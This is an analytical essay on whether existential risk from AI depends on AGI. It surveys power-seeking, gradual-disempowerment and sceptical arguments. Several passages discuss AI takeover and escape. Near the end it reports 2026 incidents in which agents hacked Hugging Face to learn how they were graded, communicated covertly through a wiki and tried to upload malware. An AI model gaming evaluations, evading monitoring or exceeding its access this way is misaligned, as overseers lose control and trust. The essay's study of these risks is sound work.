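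*Where are the red lines for AI?*, another forum post, considers it critical to work out how an AI could become dangerous without some of the abilities people associate with AGI. Some philosophers avoid this question by making power itself a premise. The argument that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument is simple, but it doesn't help identify which systems would become that powerful. Three other proposals try to describe those systems.

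### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, built the case for concern around what he called APS systems. These have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world to whoever does them very well. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
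- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

The Go program AlphaGo plans, but like Stockfish it models only its board, so it has no strategic awareness. A system that writes excellent business plans on request isn't an agentic planner unless it uses such plans to pursue its own objectives. Carlsmith otherwise keeps the conditions loose, so an APS system may consist of many smaller systems working together, and it may only be able to answer questions.

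On this account, a system can be dangerous without being AGI. Carlsmith says that a system highly skilled at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, one skilled in science could design a new virus, and one skilled at manipulation could turn an election. He chose "advanced capability" over AGI partly because of cases like these.

Carlsmith still believes breadth matters. He thinks a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a broadly skilled one and about as useful for curing cancer. Strategic awareness also requires models of the world that are "broad, informed, and sophisticated". So an APS system needs broad knowledge even if its skills are narrow. To work out what would happen if people tried to turn it off, for example, it must know a good deal about people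 and institutions, though it needn't be able to do the jobs people do.

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* links these properties more closely by assuming that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately. That seems right for strategy but is less obvious for hacking, since a system with superhuman hacking skills might know very little about governments.

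An AGI isn't necessarily an APS system either. One with the abilities of an ordinary office worker would not outperform the best humans at research or strategy, so it would fail the first condition, at least until someone ran it much faster or in great numbers. Carlsmith also deliberately set the bar for APS systems low enough to include some that might not be very threatening even in aggregate, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for the risk. His full argument needs further premises about incentives, alignment and deployment. It led him to put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

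### Agents that are better at strategy than any group of people

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post, starts by asking when humanity should count as having "lost the game" to AI. Its author finds AGI and superintelligence unhelpful for answering this because both terms leave open which abilities matter. The post proposes "strategically superhuman" agents as the milestone, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. It lists the skills this currently involves:

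- predicting what individuals and groups will do
- persuading, manipulating, delegating and building coalitions
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting the plans as events change

World-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills. The author is especially afraid of attempts to build AI systems that do their jobs.

The post argues that an AI need not be general to pose an existential risk. An AI that was worse than people at physically solving a Rubik's Cube could pay or persuade somebody to solve it, and many other gaps in its abilities might matter just as little. But the author expects no existential risk from AI agents until they are at least as good as humans at strategy. Carlsmith's virus-designing system is a possible exception, since a brilliant biologist with poor political judgement could still release something terrible.

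A system better than the best humans in all domains would by definition be better at strategy, so that level of generality would be enough to cross the threshold, though the generality of an average person would not. Crossing the threshold isn't quite enough for disaster, because the author allows that the agents' goals might be compatible with human interests, or that people might accurately model and limit what the agents can do.

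In the comments, one reader objected that the threshold moves. If people use AI to improve their own strategy, the best groups of humans improve too, and an AI might never overtake them, however powerful it became. The author accepted that this was possible but did not put much hope in it, because AI systems could use many of the same aids. Another reader imagined a small, unrestricted agent with the wrong goals, running on a laptop with little money, and argued that humanity would surely not have lost at that point. The author replied that strategic ability includes having the resources to act, so the laptop agent would not meet the threshold.

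This reply answers the objection, but if a system counts as strategically superhuman only once it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups, the milestone may come too late to serve as a warning. Power-intelligence may have a similar problem, since a system's influence depends on circumstances that change after its developer has finished testing. AGI is a vague concept, but a developer can at least check the breadth of a system's abilities before giving it any resources.

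### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) gives AGI a second meaning, in which the letters stand for autonomy (acting independently), generality (scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that have all three to a high degree, and that this combination also makes humans so effective.

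The essay's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single human can do. It rejects "human level" as a standard because people differ so much at any given task, and because an AI will be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

On this view generality is necessary for the worst dangers but not sufficient, because a system must also be autonomous and highly capable. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a limited personal assistant may be general and autonomous but weak, and a very capable general system may take few actions by itself. Aguirre proposes that developers of systems with all three properties be strictly liable for harm, and in some cases personally liable under criminal law. Developers whose systems clearly lacked one property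 would face ordinary liability for fault. He doesn't treat catastrophe as certain even when a system has all three, since he would let companies build full AGI if they can show that it is trustworthy and controllable.

Aguirre's autonomy and intelligence roughly correspond to Carlsmith's agentic planning and advanced capability, but Aguirre's third property is generality and Carlsmith's is strategic awareness. Carlsmith's account can therefore treat a narrow system that hacks computers and copies itself as very dangerous, while Aguirre's scheme would seem to grant it a safe harbour because it is narrow. But Aguirre adds in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid self-replicating systems and those designed to escape confinement. He doesn't restrict this to general systems, so he too accepts that some narrow ones are too dangerous to build.

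The safe harbour for passive systems looks the weakest. Aguirre estimated a 90% chance that AI would reach human-level agency by combining current models with known techniques, and noted that a software wrapper can turn a language model into an agent. A general but passive system may therefore need only a little engineering to have all three properties. Making a self-driving car write legal briefs would take much more work, so lack of generality may be a more durable safeguard than passivity.

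### Why generality still matters

Defenders of the AGI premise can also reply that the dangerous abilities are themselves broad. Persuading a government requires some knowledge of its laws, economy, history and people. A system like Broker might therefore be impossible to build. It could hire a chemist, but it would have to judge whether the chemist was competent and honest, and whether buying the chemical plant was a good idea. Such judgement is much harder to delegate than a task like solving a Rubik's Cube. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* defines strategic skill as a "broad space" of skills, which supports this reply.

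Breadth also helps a system get around obstacles. If a bank blocks its transfers, a system that can only hack has to find another hack or give up. A general system might persuade an employee, sue the bank, earn the money elsewhere or find a plan that needs no money. People trying to contain a general system would have to foresee every route it could take, whereas a narrow system might have only one route to guard. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes planning as a particularly flexible way to solve tasks compared with context-dependent rules of thumb, and expects an AGI that can plan to recognise the value of seeking power.

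Carlsmith gives several practical reasons to expect the most powerful systems to be general, even if nothing in their definition requires it, and also notes the benefits of specialisation. Specialised systems adapt badly when a factory changes its product, and a customer may find one assistant easier to manage than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Training may also favour generality. Developers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict text of all kinds before adapting it to specific tasks such as coding. For a job like running a company, there may be too little data to train a specialised system directly.

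A group of narrow systems might also be general as a whole. Carlsmith warns that well-coordinated specialised systems can together act as a general agent, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* lists the similar risk of "emergent agency", in which a collection of agents develops new goals or abilities.

These replies don't show that generality is strictly necessary or sufficient for danger, but the AGI premise doesn't require either. Smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. AGI could similarly raise the risk of catastrophe if the abilities that would let a system overpower people usually came with generality.

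The criticism weakens the threshold reading of the premise more than the difference reading. On the difference reading, the benefit of not building AGI depends on what people build instead. If they built a strategically brilliant system that fell short of AGI, they might avoid little of the risk. On the threshold reading, the risk jumps at human-level generality, and there is no special reason for it to jump there if it depends on power and incentives. It would jump when a system became able to outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, which might happen before or after AGI.

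## The case that the risk builds up without AGI

Some writers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if no system, or group of systems, gains the upper hand over people. They describe many systems, most doing roughly what their owners want, that together weaken the institutions people rely on until those institutions collapse or stop serving people. On this view, the risk rises gradually as AI spreads through society, with no sudden jump at AGI and no moment of takeover. A measure of one agent's influence, such as power-intelligence, could fail to reflect this risk at all.

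### AI as a risk factor for other catastrophes

The most cautious version of the case is only that AI makes other disasters more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even though it may not itself threaten humanity's future. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the countries fighting it might use nuclear or biological weapons.

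Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen considered only AI that existed in 2022 or that engineers already had a clear path to building. One of their causal chains starts with the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. These systems favour posts that provoke anger, which spreads false claims and deepens political divisions. Divided parliaments then struggle to pass laws, and people who distrust their government may refuse vaccines in a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Another chain starts with an AI arms race, which takes money and attention away from other dangers and makes a nuclear first strike more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to affect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes only through this general damage to people's ability to respond.

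Two of their pathways don't fit the pattern. AI surveillance could help a repressive regime make itself permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if no viruses or bombs were involved. And an arms race might lead developers to keep cutting corners on safety until they built a misaligned AGI, so part of the risk from current AI depends on AGI.

All these pathways are possible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much risk any of them adds. A pathway that depends on four or five uncertain steps may add very little. They also set aside the ways AI could reduce the same dangers.

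### Many small harms and one collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and argues that harms from AI could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts this accumulative hypothesis with the decisive hypothesis, in which catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. In the accumulative case, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. That event may be quite modest, because by then the economy, the political system and the armed forces are fragile, and a failure in one quickly spreads to the others.

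Her illustration, set in 2040, describes a catastrophe that none of its AI systems could have caused alone. Fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments can't restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

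The story depends on the harms making one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains why they might. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact, so that the total damage is greater than the sum of what each would do separately. Bales's general mechanism is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest:

- Inequality produces ambitious people who can't get into the elite and try to overthrow it, and the conflict weakens the state.
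- Responding to cyberattacks and engineered diseases uses up money, staff and patience.
- Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so those with the most power to act have the least reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Bales excludes the usual AGI story by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds an AI agent with insatiable goals. He describes three ways the resulting polycrisis could still end in existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries might gain extreme power and keep it. Competition might push every powerful group to hand most decisions to AI, so that nobody is in control any more. Or AI systems might take over, which would require less ability and ambition than in a healthy society because people would already have given them a lot of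 power and would be too disorganised to resist. Bales's model therefore gives people more reason to worry about power-seeking AI, even though it doesn't begin with such AI.

Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his method to NASA's practice of looking for ways a mission could fail without first proving that it will. He therefore concentrates on cases where AI does more harm than good, and says little about benefits such as better cyber defences. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show how steeply the risk rises.

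### Institutions that stop needing people

The accounts of Kasirzadeh and Bales involve visible damage, but the catastrophe that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* could happen during an economic boom. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't function without people. A company needs workers and customers, and even a dictator needs guards. If AI removed that dependence, the main reason these systems serve people would disappear, and deliberate steering would become less effective too.

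About 60% of American GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because they earn money, and others grow, ship and serve it to earn money too. If AI did the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. Culture has also depended on people, so until now an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

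People could try to use one system to correct another, but this may only move the problem from one to the other. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for people's lost wages, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either kind could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked, because society as a whole could still drift away from what people want.

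### An example from start to finish

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states is easiest to follow in an invented country, where taxes on wages bring in 60% of government revenue.

1. Companies replace staff with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs. Over twenty years, the share of revenue from wages falls from 60% to 5%. Taxes on AI companies make up the difference.
2. The government uses these taxes to pay every citizen an income. Most people live comfortably, and few object.
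3. Skilled citizens no longer bring in much revenue, so the government spends less on education. Ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, and fewer people understand how the country works.
4. Rival countries automate their armies, so this country automates its army too, and later its police.
5. A new government wants land and electricity for data centres and cuts the payments. Strikes achieve nothing because nobody needs the strikers' labour. Surveillance systems identify the organisers of a protest before it begins.

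The first three steps turn the country into something like a rentier state, political scientists' term for a state that lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore neglect its citizens. But the citizens' loss of influence becomes irreversible at step 4, when machines replace soldiers and police officers. Until then, soldiers and police officers can refuse to act against the public, and any government has to avoid antagonising them. Afterwards, citizens who want to regain influence have nothing left to withhold. They might not notice the loss for years, because the payments would still arrive and elections would still take place.

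Kulveit and colleagues don't say where the point of no return is, and they list finding such tipping points as future research. Placing it at step 4 agrees with Gubrud's argument that people limit what a state can do because they sometimes refuse to fight. The loss would be permanent for humanity only if other powerful countries went the same way, since a country that still depended on its citizens might help people elsewhere.

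### Whether the argument assumes AGI

The invented country needs AI that can run its companies, draft its laws and police its streets. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence "without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities", and that the main cause would be "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". AI that can replace people in almost everything would be AGI on most definitions, or at least a collection of systems that does the same work. Replacing soldiers and farmers would require more than AGI, because it takes capable robots as well as cognitive ability.

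Some related work openly assumes AGI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets the whole process after AGI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues themselves quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI "after it's developed" and die out as a result. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a flowchart of the scenario goes from widespread use of AI to the loss of paid work, and then to people being unable to afford basic needs. That sequence requires AI that can do most paid jobs.

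Defenders can reply that the process starts much earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If these teams work more cheaply but their output reflects human values less well, important work could begin to diverge from what people want while humans still do part of it. Severe harm may not require full automation either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over tasks until none are left. In the model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything.

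This reply only partly succeeds. It shows that gradual disempowerment could begin without AGI and become serious shortly before AGI arrives. But the extreme version, in which neither the economy nor the state needs people, assumes something very close to AGI. Kulveit and colleagues can still deny that any single system must be general, that anyone could say when the change happened, or that the AI must be misaligned with its owners.

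The other accounts assume less about AI. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI has eliminated 40% of jobs, and she says her argument holds whether the systems are general or narrow. Bales expects only that AI will match or surpass people at many tasks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument requires only the AI that existed when they wrote, except where their pathway leads to AGI. However, the less these accounts assume about AI, the harder it is to see why the damage would be permanent.

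### Whether the damage would be permanent

Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity has recovered each time. Kasirzadeh responds to this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected than earlier civilisations were. She gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply shows that a collapse could be global (what Bostrom calls scope), but not that it would be permanent (what he calls intensity). People did recover from the disruption of the pandemic. She also calls the attack on the power grids the tipping point of her scenario, but engineers can repair grids. The collapse would become irreversible only if the wars that followed destroyed people's ability to rebuild, and she doesn't say when that would happen.

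Bales argues that extreme concentration of power, or a world in which AI made the important decisions, would be an existential catastrophe provided it was permanent. He suggests that such a situation might persist because the people best placed to change it may benefit from leaving it alone, and because any group that stopped using AI might lose out to those that continued.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a strict test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Relying heavily on AI would not be enough, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. The invented country meets the test at step 4 if its neighbours have done the same, but not at step 3, because a population that has forgotten how its government works can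 learn again, though with difficulty. Once it faces an automated army, it may have no way back.

People might also resist long before step 4. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing scenarios in which feedback only makes things worse and societies slide into catastrophe without serious resistance. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, and farm workers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. China, the European Union and the United States also regulate AI so differently that they are unlikely to follow one path to what Kulveit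 and colleagues call a "global and permanent" loss of power.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that a state with advanced AI could detect and stop unrest before it became effective, and that countries which held back would fall behind those that didn't. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The wage model also suggests that people may not resist in time. If wages rise at first, workers will have little reason to strike while their bargaining power is greatest, and by the time wages collapse a strike may no longer hurt anyone. Still, Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth. Conflict could stop it, or could bring on the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes. Jedlička adds that the expectation of superhuman AI, as well as the AI itself, could cause some of the most serious disruption.

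Another objection is that even if institutions might stop needing most people, some people could still stay in charge. The forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the story rely on either misaligned AI or power concentrating among a few humans, and describes these routes as much less worrying than AI that seeks power. If people own AI systems that do what they want, those owners should keep control and could prevent the worst outcomes.

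Ownership on paper doesn't guarantee control, though. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no real say in how the government spends the money. But British kings fought to keep their power, and Parliament's side beheaded one and drove another into exile. An elite that saw its AI systems slipping out of its control might fight just as hard. If it won, most of humanity would still have lost its influence, and permanent rule by a small group would also be an existential catastrophe. So if the objection is right, the main difference is who ends up with the power, unless that group chose to share it.

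### What this means for the AGI premise

These accounts conflict most directly with the threshold reading, on which risk rises steeply near human-level generality. They have thresholds too, but in society rather than in any AI system. Kasirzadeh's comes when institutions are too fragile to absorb another shock. In the invented country, the threshold comes when the state no longer needs human soldiers, which might happen years before or after anyone announces AGI. Gradual disempowerment is the easiest of these accounts to reconcile with the threshold reading, because the risk it describes probably rises much faster as AI approaches the ability to do every job.

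Bales chose to study AI's harms and left its benefits for others to assess, as did Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. Their work is therefore of little help with the net reading, which counts the dangers AI would remove as well as those it would create.

They can all accept the difference reading, that catastrophe from AI is much likelier if someone builds AGI, but the ratio between the two risks may have to be smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from AI is 1% without AGI and 10% with it. If harms that build up without AGI add five percentage points in both cases, the risks become 6% and 15%. AGI still adds nine points, but it now multiplies the risk by two and a half instead of ten, and a world that avoided AGI would still face a 6% risk. If Bales is right that a polycrisis would make takeover easier, the 15% should be higher.

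However, any risk that appears only when AI can replace people at nearly everything belongs almost entirely on the AGI side of the comparison, so the extreme version of gradual disempowerment strengthens the difference reading. Avoiding AGI would prevent most of that risk, but only if "AGI" included collections of narrower systems. Otherwise companies could obey a ban on building any single general system and still assemble the same workforce out of specialised ones.

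## The case that AGI is no special danger

The writers discussed so far all accept that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Sceptics think nobody has given a good reason to expect one from AGI. They claim that the concept of AGI is empty, that AI is a normal technology, and that research on existential risk depends on unstated assumptions. People often treat these three claims as one, but they support different conclusions. For example, if the concept of AGI is empty, the claim that AGI is safe is also meaningless, so anyone who wants to reassure the public needs a further argument.

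### Whether "AGI" means anything

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, challenged the AGI premise in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, disputing what defenders of the premise say about generality, autonomy and power.

Mueller argues that nobody has a workable definition of generality in a machine. Any test needs a list of tasks, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Commercial definitions support his argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, points to an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a system that was extraordinarily good at placing advertisements might count as AGI even if it were narrow, and a general system might not count if its owner gave it away.

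Mueller also argues that people infer autonomy from laboratory anecdotes. When a system does something researchers didn't want in an artificial situation, commentators conclude that machines are developing wills of their own. But the researchers chose the goal, the tools and the situation, so the result may reflect the set-up more than the machine.

This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them on an evaluation. The evaluation was artificial, but the company they hacked was real. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and that seems fair, since an agent can pursue a good score without having a will. But the case for the AGI premise doesn't depend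 on machines having wills, as MIRI argued using the example of the chess program Stockfish.

Mueller's objection about power is the most serious. He thinks people who fear AGI assume that power follows from intelligence. They describe a machine that thinks better than any human, and then assume it would control factories, armies and governments. If that inference fails, so does the step in MIRI's argument where a superintelligence takes power from humanity.

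A simple answer to the objection about generality is that a vague boundary doesn't make the systems beyond it safe. Nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to count as a mountain, but climbers still run short of oxygen on Everest. A system that did every job better than any human would be an AGI on any definition, and we could still ask how dangerous it would be. This answer supports the difference reading of the premise, which compares a world that has such systems with one that doesn't. It gives much weaker support to the threshold reading, because anyone who claims that risk rises steeply at AGI ought to be able to say roughly where AGI begins.

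### Who gains from the idea

AI Now is more interested in how the idea of AGI helps the companies that promote it than in whether AGI is possible. If AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for larger data centres. Governments also have an excuse not to regulate the systems people already use if another company will build AGI when one refuses. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's harm to the climate, saying that people aren't set up to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing so. Unlike earlier promoters of technical fixes, promoters of AGI don't have to explain how it would work.

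The promises made for AGI have a precedent from before the term was fashionable. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI and new military capabilities at a time when Americans feared that Japan would dominate the field. The initiative did not meet even its own goals. AI Now also argues that talk of AGI pushes aside people with practical knowledge, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI. It blames both those who warn of extinction and those who promise miracles, because both make AI look all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

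AI Now cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the agents of 2026, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI is undefined, since researchers can't judge whether a method will produce something undefined. AI Now also repeats the view that large models only remix what people have already made. Whether or not that is true, a system can break into a company by recombining known techniques.

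The argument about motives is a reason to discount what companies say about how close AGI is. It doesn't show whether AGI would be dangerous, because companies can profit from the fear of a real danger, as arms manufacturers do with war.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine a closely related complaint, which they call the Distraction Argument. They reconstruct it from newspaper articles and blog posts, and give it two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

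- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation.
- Companies get to frame the debate around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of existential risk draws investment to AI, gives executives more influence over the debate, or distracts from current harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the investment and the concern about risk. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such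 as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if catastrophic risk were crowding out current problems. Attention to one problem doesn't always reduce attention to another, though they accept that some distraction probably occurs.

Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Still, even if the Distraction Argument were sound, it would not count against the AGI premise, because warnings about a risk can distract people whether or not the risk is real.

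### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that doing so won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

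Like Mueller, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. They split intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. They think humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence. An accountant may be capable of embezzling a company's money but can't do so without access to the accounts, and companies use audits and second signatures to guard against it. The damage an accountant can do therefore depends largely on the company's procedures rather than the accountant's skill.

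In the essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people care about AGI because of its expected effects but have to define it by properties of the system. The link between the two is weak because the effects depend so much on the environment in which the system operates. They conclude that nobody can properly identify an AGI until its effects are known, so announcements like Jensen Huang's are premature by definition. They also conclude that there is no critical point in AI development at which it becomes infeasible for humanity to stay in control.

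*Defining dangerous AI* also ties a system's influence to its surroundings, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful because they expect people to keep designing those surroundings.

Their other main idea is that technologies spread slowly. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which is the development of products that use them, and diffusion, which is the adoption of those products. In an example from Jotwell, a website where academics review legal scholarship, creating the next large language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage takes time, since companies have to turn a capability into a product, customers have to reorganise their work, and both have to deal with regulators.

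In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress. Cotra asked whether AI might instead learn in areas where data is easy to collect and transfer the skill elsewhere. That depends on how general AI can become, and if it could transfer skills well, much of the delay would disappear.

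### Where slow adoption doesn't help

Slow diffusion would reduce some of the dangers. Gradual disempowerment, for instance, requires companies and governments to hand most of their work to AI, so slower adoption would give people longer to react.

The argument from slow adoption is a poor answer to deliberate attacks. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's views on jobs and growth but not on risk. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse has always relied on a separate claim about whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Slow adoption could even make matters worse, because a hospital has to test and install new defences while a criminal can use a new tool the same day.

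They want governments to make society more resilient to attacks, and are wary of trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Nuclear non-proliferation worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, since its core techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading systems within months. Resilience is a sensible policy if the danger is spread across many uses of AI, but it would be a poor substitute for prevention if a single system could overpower everybody.

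Other critics say the essay proves too little. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that a technology can have gradual effects without being normal. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself so quickly that today's limits won't matter. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers that the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving itself.

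Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025, but say that progress won't necessarily stop there and that they don't know what comes next. They see no need to look further ahead because they reject a sudden leap to superintelligence. So they might be right about the next few decades, and the AGI premise could still hold after that.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

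The journalist Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that the reports that summer should make people afraid. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, were unconvinced, though they agreed that AI poses risks. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) gave the most detailed sceptical response in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, and changed their minds about some things but not others.

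Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate with one another when they weren't supposed to, and had tried to upload malicious software to a public code repository. Many AI safety researchers saw this as a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while security professionals mostly thought the company had skipped basic precautions.

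Kapoor and Narayanan side more with the security professionals. They say known methods of AI control (restricting and monitoring agents) would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment. But they don't think control is solved, and they expect it to keep up with AI only if companies invest in it. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They think people should identify specific risks and defend against each, starting with cyberattacks, which agents can carry out on their own.

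They concede that in 2025 they paid too little attention to what might go wrong while companies are still developing and testing a system, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one domain, such as hacking, while lagging in others.

The first two concessions damage the original argument. Slow adoption does not protect against a system that escapes before its developer releases it. The distinction between capability and power is reassuring only if somebody limits the system's power, and in this case OpenAI limited it poorly. The agents used their capability to get access that nobody had meant to give them. The third concession weakens both sides' arguments, because rapid progress in hacking alone is a reason to worry about AI but not about generality.

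They think their continuity hypothesis has held up. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. If AI's dangers always appear in weak form first, people can correct course, and no single system is likely to take the world by surprise.

The warning came before any disaster, but some months after the behaviour began. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026), writing a year after the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was worse than the company had implied. Also, we know only about the agents that failed to stay hidden. This doesn't show that others stayed hidden, but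 it makes the clumsiness of the known agents weak evidence about how well a more capable one would hide.

### What the research takes for granted

Other sceptics have looked at the quality of the research. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the assumptions in academic papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and found 233 results. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 81 papers, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one. They examined how the papers define AI and link it to risk, how they treat time and probability, and what material, economic and political conditions they describe.

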